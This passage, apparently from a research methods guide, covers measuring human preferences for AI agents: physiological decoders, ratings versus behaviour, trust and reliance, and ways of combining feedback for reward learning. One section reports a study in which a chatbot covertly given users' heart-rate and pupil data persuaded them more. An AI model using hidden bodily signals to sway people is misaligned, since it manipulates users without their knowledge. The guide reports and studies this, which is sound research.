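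A decoder trained on participants' answers also reproduces the faults in those answers. If participants press "Satisfied" out of politeness, a decoder that predicts their answers perfectly will predict "Satisfied" even when they are not. Researchers can use it to replace some button presses, but not as an independent check on them.

### When most alarms are false

Zhang and colleagues tested their decoder on equal numbers of satisfying and unsatisfying images. A good agent makes mistakes far less than half the time, and the rarer its mistakes are, the more likely an alarm from the decoder is to be false.

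Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 80% of an agent's good actions and 80% of its bad ones, and 10% of the agent's actions are bad. Out of 1,000 actions, the decoder flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 good ones. Only 80 of its 260 flags are correct, or about 31%. If half the actions were bad, 80% of its flags would be correct.

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. In the same example, a decoder that never raised an alarm would be right 90% of the time. Kim's thesis reports accuracies of 70% to 90% for most people's error signals, but these figures are hard to judge without knowing what share of the recordings contained errors.

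False alarms do the most harm when a system acts on each one. Zhang and colleagues' system rewrites the prompt and generates a new image whenever the decoder detects dissatisfaction. If people disliked only one image in ten, about two thirds of the images it replaced would be ones they were happy with.

An alarm is stronger evidence that an action is bad when the decoder raises it for several people watching the same action. Before any alarm, the odds that an action is bad are 1 to 9. The decoder flags 80% of bad actions and 20% of good ones, so each alarm multiplies the odds by 4. Alarms for two people bring the odds to 16 to 9, or a 64% chance that the action was bad. With three people, the chance is 88%. These figures hold only if the false alarms are independent, and a good but startling action may cause false alarms for all three people.

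Repetition can also make a noisy decoder useful in training. Suppose it outputs a *p* of 0.8 for every alarm and 0.2 otherwise. The formula from the robot-arm study then gives a good action an average reward of 0.18 and a bad one −0.18, before weighting. Over many attempts, the agent can learn to tell good actions from bad ones even though most alarms are false.

The decoder's errors also make it harder for a developer to compare two agents. If 10% of Red's actions and 5% of Blue's are bad, the decoder will raise alarms on 26% of Red's actions and 23% of Blue's, so Red will look only slightly worse even though its actions are bad twice as often. To detect the difference 80% of the time, the developer would need about 3,200 independent actions from each agent, compared with about 430 if someone could identify the bad actions without error.

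### What the sensors save and what they cost

The clearest advantage of physiological signals is that they are continuous. A questionnaire after four games of Hanabi gives one rating for dozens of moves, while EEG can show a reaction to each move without interrupting the player. This is most useful for finding specific moments that the researcher can ask the player about afterwards.

Some signals, such as the error-related potential, are also hard to fake, though anyone can look away from a screen or slow their breathing. Even an involuntary response can depend on expectations. If a researcher hints that Red is unreliable, its mistakes may surprise the woman less. Stites and colleagues tested something similar by telling half their participants which letter the program handled worse. This made no clear difference to the brain responses or the trust ratings, but each group had only about 12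 people.

Sensors avoid interrupting people only once the decoder works, because someone must first sit through a calibration session and label examples. Zhang and colleagues needed about an hour and a half per person to record 130 judgements that participants were already giving by pressing a button. Button presses are easier to collect and more accurate for people who can make them, but the decoder may be much more useful for people who cannot.

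Movement and poor contact also make some data unusable. Stites and colleagues discarded an average of 21.5% of their EEG trials, and over three quarters for one participant. Sun and colleagues lost skin conductance data from six of their 40 participants and gaze data from two. The lost data may not be a random sample, since people who laugh or throw up their hands at an agent's mistake are moving just when they are reacting strongly. fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG but is slower.

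Physiological studies are usually small because they need equipment and laboratory time. The EEG and fNIRS studies described here had between 10 and 25 participants, less than a tenth as many as in Mayer and colleagues' online questionnaire. Sensors in watches and headsets could make larger studies possible, but with less detailed data. One such headset reports heart rate only once a second, which is not often enough to measure the variation between beats.

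### Hidden sensing

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used that headset to study what an AI system might do with the signals. In virtual reality, 24 people talked with a chatbot that argued against their opinions on subjects such as education and social media. In half the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupils. Participants learned about this only after the first two of their four conversations.

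In the first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. Once people knew about the sensing, the gap in rated persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. The informed conversations always came last, so the order may partly explain this drop.

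The chatbot may have been more persuasive because of its instructions rather than the measurements. When it received measurements, it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In the other conversations, it had neither the measurements nor these instructions. Testing a chatbot that was told to adapt its tone but given no measurements, or false ones, would have separated the two explanations. Wei and colleagues treat the signals as ambiguous clues and did not test whether the chatbot inferred anyone's emotions correctly. A system could therefore use people's bodily data to influence them without correctly identifying their emotions.

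People can decline to answer a question, but they have little control over their pulse and may not know what a company can infer from it. Wei and colleagues recommend letting users inspect how a system adapts to their signals and offering a mode without sensing. A developer who records such signals to evaluate an agent should also withhold them from the agent during the test. Otherwise the agent could use people's reactions to win them over, and the evaluation would no longer measure how they respond to the agent they will use outside the test.

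## Finding out why the measures disagree

Ratings, choices and skin conductance may each suggest that a person prefers a different agent. The woman in the opening example rated Red higher for teamwork, then spent most evenings playing with Blue. A researcher who kept only the measure that seemed more trustworthy would lose a clue to what she wants.

Six causes are worth checking. Her rating or her choices may be noisy enough to change if she repeated them. She may have changed her mind between the two measurements. The two measures may concern different things, since being a good teammate is only one reason to play with a bot. Politeness or a mistaken belief may have biased her answer. Something may have constrained her behaviour, such as Red's slow loading. Finally, she may have mixed preferences, valuing Red's teamwork but enjoying Blue more.

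It makes sense to check these causes in that order. A researcher can often test for noise with existing data, and can check the timing and wording of the questions without recruiting anyone. Biased answers and constrained behaviour usually take a new experiment. Conflict within the person comes last because the other causes can easily be mistaken for it. Several causes may also operate at once.

### Unreliable measures

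The attenuation formula shows how much random error weakens the observed relation between two measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than error. Suppose the true correlation between people's liking for an agent and their tendency to choose it is 0.7. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the behavioural measure is a single choice with a reliability of 0.4, the researcher will see a correlation of about 0.7 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.42. Liking and choice will seem to share 18% of their variation when they actually share 49%.

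The best remedy is to collect more behavioural data. If each person makes four such choices instead of one, and the errors are independent, the reliability of the average rises from 0.4 to about 0.73 and the expected correlation from 0.42 to 0.57.

The earlier correction for the Hanabi ratings applies this formula in reverse, and it works only with a good estimate of reliability. If a small retest gave an estimate of 0.2 instead of 0.4 for the reliability of the choice, the corrected correlation would be 0.99, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire and the choice measure the same thing.

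Weak correlations of this kind are common in psychology. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) collected results on self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. Average correlations between questionnaires and behavioural tasks ranged from 0 to 0.20.

They blame part of the disagreement on how psychologists design tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. Nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount. That makes the effect easy to reproduce, but it leaves little difference between people for a questionnaire to predict. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox.

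The same thing can happen with agents. If 95 out of 100 people choose Blue over Red, the result is very clear, but you can tell almost nothing from the choices about who likes Blue most, so they will barely correlate with even an excellent questionnaire. Two measures can therefore correlate weakly across people and still agree completely about which agent is better. A developer choosing whether to release Red or Blue needs the averages to agree, as they did in the Coins experiments. A developer who wants to give each user the agent that suits them needs the measures to agree within each person, which is much harder to achieve.

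Unreliability does not explain all of the disagreement. Dang and colleagues point out that some reliable behavioural tasks still have little relation to questionnaires, and that correcting for error does not always help. A questionnaire usually asks how people behave in general, while a task records how well they do in one unusual situation when they are trying hard. In one study they cite, manipulative and narcissistic people did about as well as others on a reliable test of empathy but described themselves quite differently. Apparently they could empathise but were not inclined to. Similarly, if the woman is offered a bonus for points, her play may show how well she can work with Red when she makes an effort, while her questionnaire answers describe an ordinary game.

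Later studies support this caution about behavioural tasks. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* found that people's scores on a task that required them to stop a movement were largely independent of their self-reports. It also cites a large study in which behavioural measures of impulsivity were less repeatable than self-reports. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, questionnaires predicted outcomes for French students in low-income schools better than a behavioural task did. Physiological signals may not agree with self-reports either. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* detected no correlation between people's reported fear and their physiological response to a virtual height.

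All these studies measured lasting traits or fear, so a developer can't use them to work out how closely people's ratings of an agent should match their choices. They do show that a behavioural measure needs the same checks as a questionnaire before anyone treats it as the truth.

### Liking and wanting

If both measures are reliable, the next step is to compare when they were taken. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people long enough to see opinions change. They recruited 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions about a month later.

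The researchers made five versions of one language model with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The most relationship-seeking version was warm and chatty, and claimed to have feelings and experiences. The most relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal. Each person talked to one version, assigned at random.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and rose at about the same rate for the relationship-avoiding ones. Signs of attachment grew over the same four weeks.

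| Outcome | Type of measure | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | Self-report after every conversation | 11 points higher at first, 4 points higher at the end |
| How helpful it was | Self-report after every conversation | No clear difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Self-report every week | 6 points higher on average, with a growing gap |
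| Feeling understood by the AI | Self-report every week | 10 points higher on average, with a shrinking gap |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | Self-report at the end | 6 points higher |
| Staying to say goodbye to the AI | Behaviour at the end | No clear difference |

Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

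However, almost all the evidence for wanting comes from self-reports. The one behavioural measure came last, when participants learned that the researchers were about to shut down the AI and could either say goodbye to it or leave at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, yet 44% did it. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who left (66 against 36 out of 100), so self-report and behaviour agreed here.

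But people were not significantly more likely, on average, to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions, because goodbyes were most common with a moderately friendly AI and also fairly common with the coldest one. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which suggests that politeness doesn't fully explain the goodbyes, though the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

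Kirk and colleagues also looked for the pattern in individuals, and found that 23% of people came to like their AI less while growing sadder about the end of their conversations. Across the whole group, 41% came to like their AI less and 68% became sadder, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The actual figure was lower, which means liking and wanting still tended to move together. The comparison between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

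For a developer, the finding about engagingness is the more certain one. A first-day rating would have greatly overstated how much more people enjoyed the friendly versions by the end of the month. If a first-day rating disagrees with usage records from the fourth week, the developer should collect new ratings that week before deciding that people don't act on what they say. To test wanting directly, the developer could stop paying people at the end of the month and offer them both a friendly and a formal version to use in their own time.

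### Trust and reliance

Two measures taken on the same day can still disagree because they concern different things. People's general priorities are a poor guide to how they will rate a particular reply, and a team's score in Hanabi is a poor guide to what the bot was like to play with. Researchers have studied this problem most closely by comparing trust with reliance.

Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, conclude that trust ratings and reliance are generally positively correlated, though the strength of the correlation varies widely.

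*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments that disagree about whether people's reported trust matches their behaviour. Yu and colleagues found a strong relation between the two. Wiegmann and colleagues found that people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it. Schmitt and colleagues had people answer comprehension questions with help from a chatbot, and found a gap between reported trust and behaviour large enough that they named it the "trust reliance paradox".

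Research on newer systems has also found both patterns, sometimes in the same experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. More than half of those who had approved the budget switched to rejecting it. People who considered the assistant more competent were somewhat more likely to end up siding with it. But people who said they knew more about AI were more likely to follow the assistant, even though they trusted it less.

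Yazan and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people may have used the assistant's arguments without thinking highly of the assistant, or may have been overconfident in their ability to judge those arguments. The experiment can't show whether either explanation is right. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have adjusted the rating to fit the decision. The decision also had no consequences, so it was closer to a stated preference.

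The strongest agreement between trust ratings and behaviour comes from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. On problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed, the correlations between trust before the problem and switching to the AI's answer were between 0.80 and 0.95.

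These figures are based on averages, however. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the problems by people's trust at the start of each one, calculated the share of switches at each trust level, and correlated those shares with the levels. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, and a developer would have to predict that variation.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose every level of trust is equally common, and the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at a trust of 0 to 70% at a trust of 10. With enough data, the correlation between trust level and the share of people who switch at that level will be almost 1, but the correlation between trust and individual decisions will be only 0.25. Someone using trust to predict whether a person will switch would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

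Pooling participants' data also mixes differences between people with changes in each person over time. Suppose half the participants always report trust of 8 and switch on 70% of problems, and the other half always report trust of 3 and switch on 40%. Higher trust will go with more switching in the pooled data, even though nobody's trust changed. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge the related problem that a person with generally low trust contributes more than their share of the low-trust decisions.

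The averages are still useful for some purposes. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Showing people an explanation only when their trust was low reduced how often they rejected correct advice. But when the researchers tried to infer a person's trust from the record of the interaction, none of their methods was accurate enough.

To learn about individuals, a researcher needs many similar decisions from each person. Love and colleagues had 89 people repeatedly estimate how much of a display was blue and how much was orange. After each estimate, a machine recommended a figure, and the person could revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the recommendation:

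weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the machine recommend 60% and moves to 46% has given the recommendation a weight of 0.3, because they moved 30% of the way towards it. But an average weight of 0.3 could also come from someone who ignores the machine seven times out of ten and copies it the other three. Love and colleagues collected enough decisions from each person to tell these habits apart. Most commonly, people simply compromised between the two figures, although some gave less weight to recommendations far from their own estimate, and others gave more. If people also rated their trust after every block of decisions, researchers could use the same design to test whether trust and reliance rise and fall together within a person.

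Even a perfect measure of how often people rely on an agent would not show whether they rely on it wisely. Suppose an AI is right on 70 problems out of 100, and two doctors each accept its advice 70 times. The first accepts all 70 correct answers, while the second accepts 49 correct answers and 21 wrong ones. Only the first can tell when the AI is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, argues that trust ratings can't reveal this difference.

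### Perceived and actual help

A sincere answer can still be wrong. The best-known example in AI research is a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers with long experience of the projects they were working on. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed on each one.

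Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. On average, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the programmers' estimate implies about 48 minutes.

The trial tested a belief about time, not a preference. A programmer who knew that AI was slowing her down could still prefer to use it because the work was less tiring. The false belief matters to a study of preference if she likes the agent because she thinks it saves time. A researcher can check this by showing people their measured times and asking again which way of working they prefer. If many change their answer, their original preference depended on the mistake.

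The tools in that trial are now well out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a new experiment, begun in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 others. The returning programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR still thought it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more than it had in early 2025, and that the new estimates of the speedup were too low.

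The estimates were probably too low because programmers avoided working without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. One finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Suppose 100 tasks would each take the same time without AI, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60. The average saving is 20%. If programmers hold back 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be only 7%.

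Some people gave up the experiment's pay of $50 an hour rather than do half their work without AI. Their choice spoiled the measurement of speed, but it is better evidence that they wanted to use AI than any rating would be. It is still imperfect evidence, because the original trial had paid $150 an hour and METR thinks the lower rate also put people off. Since the alternative was no AI at all, the choice also does not show which agent they preferred.

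Later self-reports give much higher figures for the benefits of AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that hardly matter. For example, a researcher might build a dashboard nobody needs in an hour, when it would once have taken a week.

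METR has doubts about the size of these reported gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic.

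The survey came closer to measuring preference when it asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. Nobody had to pay, though, and METR considers the evidence weak, partly because it had a language model estimate the salaries. METR suggests that future studies actually take away some people's access for a month. A researcher could ask each person for the lowest payment they would accept to give up the tool, and carry out the exchange for a few people chosen at random. People could then end up worse off if they named too high or too low a price.

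The payment would also have to go to the person using the agent, because an employee may gain little from working faster when the employer gets most of the benefit. If the employer also chooses the tool, a researcher learns more about employees' preferences by temporarily removing that constraint, for example by letting them use either of two agents at the same price and speed.

### Preferring an agent with a known cost

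Sometimes the measures still disagree even though they are accurate and people know what they are giving up. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 computer science students who had to build a web page for a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

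Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. But when they answered questions about their own code without seeing it, they did much worse than the other students, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. All the students then had to add features to their code using only the chatbot. The agent group started with better code but did not do much better at this task. They seem to have lost much of their advantage because they understood the code less well.

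The students who had used the agent were aware that they understood their code less well. They rated their understanding lower than the other group did, and across the study these ratings correlated with the students' scores on the questions. Yet students in both groups said they would rather use the agent than the chatbot for new tasks. They liked its speed and ease. One student rarely checked the agent's changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

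People in the METR trial were mistaken about what AI was doing for them, but the students had a fairly accurate picture and still preferred the agent. A developer would judge the agent better by the students' preferences but worse by their understanding of the code. Measuring either more accurately would not resolve the disagreement, because the students wanted both easy work and code they understood.

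The students' preference may still have depended on the circumstances. They did not know at the start that they would have to take a test of their understanding or extend the code without the agent. When they stated their preference, they had used only one of the two tools in the study, and their answer had no consequences. In a follow-up, every student could try both tools and then choose one for a new project. A random half would learn beforehand that they would later have to change the code by themselves. If this half chose the chatbot much more often than the other half, the original preference reflected a task in which understanding hardly mattered. If they still chose the agent, they would be knowingly accepting a poorer understanding of the code.

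Many students preferred being able to switch between the two tools, which may be the most useful result for a developer. Someone with conflicting aims may not have a single favourite, and forcing them to name one hides the conflict.

### Matching the pattern to a test

The table lists common patterns of disagreement in the order a researcher should consider them. A pattern only suggests a cause, so the researcher should use the follow-up test to check it.

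| Pattern | Likely cause | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| The same people give different answers or make different choices when they repeat the study | Unreliable measures | Average several ratings and several choices per person, then compare again |
| Ratings and choices favour the same agent on average but correlate weakly across people | Too little difference between people, or too few choices from each | Collect many similar choices and analyse each person separately |
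| Ratings from the first day do not match use in the fourth week | Different moments | Take both measures at the start and again at the end |
| People trust an agent less but follow its advice more | Different objects | Ask about the particular advice, and record whether people accept it when it is wrong |
| Ratings rise when the agent's developer is in the room | Biased answers | Collect anonymous ratings, and tell random halves of the group to expect different winners |
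| People report savings that the clock does not show | Mistaken belief | Show them their measured times and ask for their preference again |
| People keep using an agent they rate poorly | Constrained behaviour | Offer another agent at the same price and speed |
| Both measures are stable, people know the costs, and the disagreement remains | Conflict within the person | Let them choose again when the cost will affect them, and include the option of using both |

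## Combining the measures

A developer with ratings, choices and perhaps some sensor readings still has to decide between Red and Blue. They can report the measures separately, merge them into one estimate of preference, or use them all to train an agent. Each approach depends on a different assumption about how the measures relate.

| Approach | What the researcher does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
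| Separate reporting | Reports every measure, having decided beforehand which one settles which claim | Each claim has a measure that suits it |
| One hidden preference | Treats the measures as noisy readings of the same preference | The measures respond to the same thing, and their biases are known or zero |
| Reward learning | Looks for the reward that best explains all the feedback people gave | One reward lies behind every kind of feedback, and the researcher knows how people give each kind |

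### Deciding beforehand which measure counts

Reporting each measure separately requires the fewest assumptions. Before collecting any data, the developer writes down that it will use ratings to decide whether people like Blue more than Red after a first session, and choices made after a month to decide whether they still prefer it. If the ratings then favour Red and the choices favour Blue, the developer reports both results without averaging them.

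However, this wastes information when two measures do reflect the same preference. Suppose ratings and choices each favour Blue with a *p*-value of 0.13. Neither result is convincing alone, but if they are independent readings of one preference, their combined *p*-value is about 0.03.

### Checking that two measures concern the same preference

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to check whether measures reflect the same quality. The researcher measures at least two qualities by at least two methods and correlates every measure with every other. For Red and Blue, the qualities could be how much people like each bot and how skilled they think it is. A questionnaire can ask about both. The behavioural measures could be how many free games people play with each bot, for liking, and which bot they bet will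 score higher, for perceived skill.

The two measures of liking should agree with each other more than the ratings of liking and skill do, even though those ratings come from the same form. The table shows this comparison for an invented example from Campbell and Fiske and for real data on schoolchildren from 1934, collected through classmates' ratings and a word-association test.

| What the two measures share | Example with the bots | Invented example | Schoolchildren |
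|---|---|---|---|
| The quality only | Liking as rated, liking as shown by free games | 0.57 | 0.13 (courtesy by both methods) |
| The method only | Liking as rated, skill as rated | 0.51 | 0.74 (courtesy and honesty, both rated by classmates) |
| Neither | Skill as rated, liking as shown by free games | 0.22 | 0.14 (honesty rated by classmates, courtesy from the test) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Measures of the same quality should correlate well above zero, more than measures that share neither quality nor method, and more than measures that share only a method. The qualities should also relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses. The invented figures meet the first three requirements, and the gap between 0.51 and 0.22 shows how much a shared method can raise a correlation.

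The schoolchildren's figures fail badly, partly because the word-association measure of courtesy had a reliability of only 0.28. But correcting for unreliability raises the correlation only from 0.13 to 0.27. Classmates seem to have had a general opinion of each child, which is a halo effect.

Behavioural measures can fail in the same way. In a 1937 study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with another apparatus. If a developer measures both liking and trust from the same usage log, people may score high on both simply because they use the software a lot.

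Campbell and Fiske found that few published measures passed the check. Psychologists still use it, and Marsh et al. (2026) extend it with latent correlations, which estimate what the correlations would be without random error. Their extension would help with agents, because single choices are often unreliable. Measures can also fail the check just because nearly everyone prefers Blue.

### Weighing three readings

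If the measures pass, the developer can combine them by giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose the developer has measured in three ways how much more users like Blue than Red on average, and has converted the results to one scale on which positive numbers favour Blue. The developer's prior, an estimate made before seeing the data, has a mean of 0, because neither bot was the favourite, and a variance of 1.

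The weight of each source is 1 divided by its error variance:

| Source | Reading | Error variance | Weight | Weight × reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Questionnaire | 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Partner choice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Bodily signal | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 7.5 | 3.85 |

The combined estimate is 3.85 / 7.5, or about 0.51. Its variance is 1 / 7.5, so its standard deviation is about 0.37. Together they give a 92% probability that users prefer Blue. The bodily signal contributes almost nothing, since without it the estimate is still 0.51 and the standard deviation is only about 3% larger.

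If politeness added 0.3 to the questionnaire reading, the reading should have been 0.5. The estimate then falls to 2.65 / 7.5, or about 0.35, and the probability that users prefer Blue falls to 83%. The questionnaire and the partner choice differ by 0.6, but with these error variances a gap of that size is quite likely to occur by chance, so the data don't reveal the bias.

More respondents would have made the bias's effect worse without revealing the bias. With four times as many, the questionnaire's error variance falls to about 0.06 and its weight rises to 16. If the questionnaire still gives 0.8, the combined estimate is 0.69, when it should be 0.44. The error due to politeness grows from 0.16 to 0.25 because the calculation now gives more weight to the biased measure.

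To find the bias, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison between anonymous answers and answers given to the researcher in person. A developer who suspects a bias of about 0.3 but doesn't know its direction can add 0.3², or 0.09, to the questionnaire's error variance. The questionnaire's weight can then never exceed 1/0.09, or about 11, however many people answer.

### Stated and revealed preferences in one model

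The example takes for granted that the developer can put ratings and choices on one scale. Economists face a similar problem when they combine hypothetical choices with real ones. They need the hypothetical ones because nobody can really choose a product that doesn't exist yet. In 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed estimating the same utilities from both kinds of data while allowing one kind to be noisier. For two agents, the model is:

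real choices: log-odds of choosing Blue = *U*(Blue) − *U*(Red)

stated choices: log-odds of choosing Blue = *μ* × (*U*(Blue) − *U*(Red))

The noise scale *μ* is below 1 if stated choices are noisier than real ones. If Blue's utility is one unit higher and *μ* is 0.5, people choose Blue 73% of the time when the choice is real and 62% when it is hypothetical. Without *μ*, the researcher would mistake the extra noise for a weaker preference.

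The scale can't correct a bias towards one agent, because it only moves the stated choices closer to or further from an even split. The researcher can represent such a bias by adding a constant to the second equation. But with just two agents and no other information, the constant could explain any stated result, so the stated choices would no longer help show which agent people prefer. They become useful again when the researcher varies something else, such as each agent's speed or price.

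*Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) tested the method on transport. An app recorded about 14,500 trips by 100 people in and around Toronto and Montréal. It also asked 622 hypothetical questions based on those trips, such as whether the person would switch to another form of transport next time. The estimated *μ* was 0.298, so the stated choices seemed very noisy. When the researchers kept only the real trips that had prompted a question, *μ* rose to 0.491. They concluded that much of the apparent noise came from having so many more real trips than hypothetical choices.

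Adding the stated choices did not improve the predictions. The model based on real trips alone predicted 82.0% of the trips left out of the fitting, and the joint model predicted 81.8%. This test favoured the model based on real trips, because the trips to be predicted were more real trips by the same people. The joint model could also include electric scooters and shared electric bikes, which appeared only in the hypothetical questions, although its estimate of their general appeal was very imprecise. A developer with many usage records may therefore gain little from hypothetical questions about existing agents, but might need them to predict how people would respond to a new one.

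*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses stated choices without assuming that people would act on them. It treats the answers as clues to what kind of person is answering. Someone who expects to take a job at any wage differs from someone who would take it only at a high wage, even if both exaggerate. The paper compares the real choices of people who gave similar answers, then averages the results over everyone.

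They applied this method to a US survey that asked people how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor, and later recorded what happened. The answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from people's actual choices was smaller, and the combined estimate was close to that smaller figure. The same approach could help with usage records, where the people who choose Blue may differ from those who choose Red. It works only if the answers capture the differences that affect both which agent people use and whether they keep it.

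### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

Developers who train agents have more kinds of feedback to combine, including corrections, interruptions and praise. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that researchers can describe many of these as choices, even when nobody gave the person any options. To do this, they work out what else the person could have done and what agent behaviour each option stands for.

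| What the person does | What they could have done | What behaviour the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two robot movements | Picked the other | The two movements |
| Switches the robot off | Nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Punishes the robot | Rewarded it | What they expected it to do, or what it did |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it differently | The path the arm would take after each push |

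The model then assumes that people are more likely to choose options with a higher reward:

chance of choosing an option = exp(*β* × its reward) / sum of exp(*β* × reward) over all the options

The coefficient *β* describes how reliably people choose the better option, and it can differ between kinds of feedback. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, and *β* serves the same purpose as the economists' noise scale. To combine pieces of feedback, the researcher multiplies their probabilities.

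Suppose a developer thinks a programmer is equally likely to prefer small edits or large ones, and that the preference is worth one unit of reward either way. The programmer interrupts an agent that has started to rewrite a whole file. If *β* is 1 for interruptions, and interrupting leads to a smaller edit, the interruption multiplies the odds that she prefers small edits by about 2.7. Later she compares two finished edits and picks the smaller one. If *β* is 2 for comparisons, that choice multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Together, the interruption and the choice raise the odds from even to about 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

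That conclusion depends on guessing her options correctly. If she interrupted because she remembered something missing from her request, the interruption isn't evidence about edit size, and the probability should be 88%. Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. They also accept that some feedback won't fit the model. Sweating, for example, isn't a choice, so a researcher would need to describe skin conductance differently, perhaps by how often it rises after good and bad moves.

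Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known. This may not hold if, for example, five complaints in one afternoon all come from the same bad mood.

### Whether combinations beat the best single measure

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) looked for one reward that would explain four kinds of simulated feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings, and signals to stop. They then trained agents on the learned reward and scored them on a scale where 0 matched random behaviour and 100 matched an agent trained on the true reward.

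| Task | Best single kind of feedback | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world with a cliff | 84 | 100 |
| Grid world with few rewards | 95 | 100 |
| Grid world with a trap | 78 | 95 |
| Balancing a pole | 100 | 100 |
| Swinging up a jointed pendulum | 100 | 98 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 116 | 94 |

The combination won in the three grid worlds, tied on one task and lost on two. In the spacecraft task, demonstrations alone did much better than the combination. The comparison favoured the combination, because it received the full amount of every kind of feedback. When Baur and colleagues kept the total amount of feedback fixed, a single informative kind often beat a mixture in the grid worlds, but mixtures matched or beat the best single kind on the other tasks.

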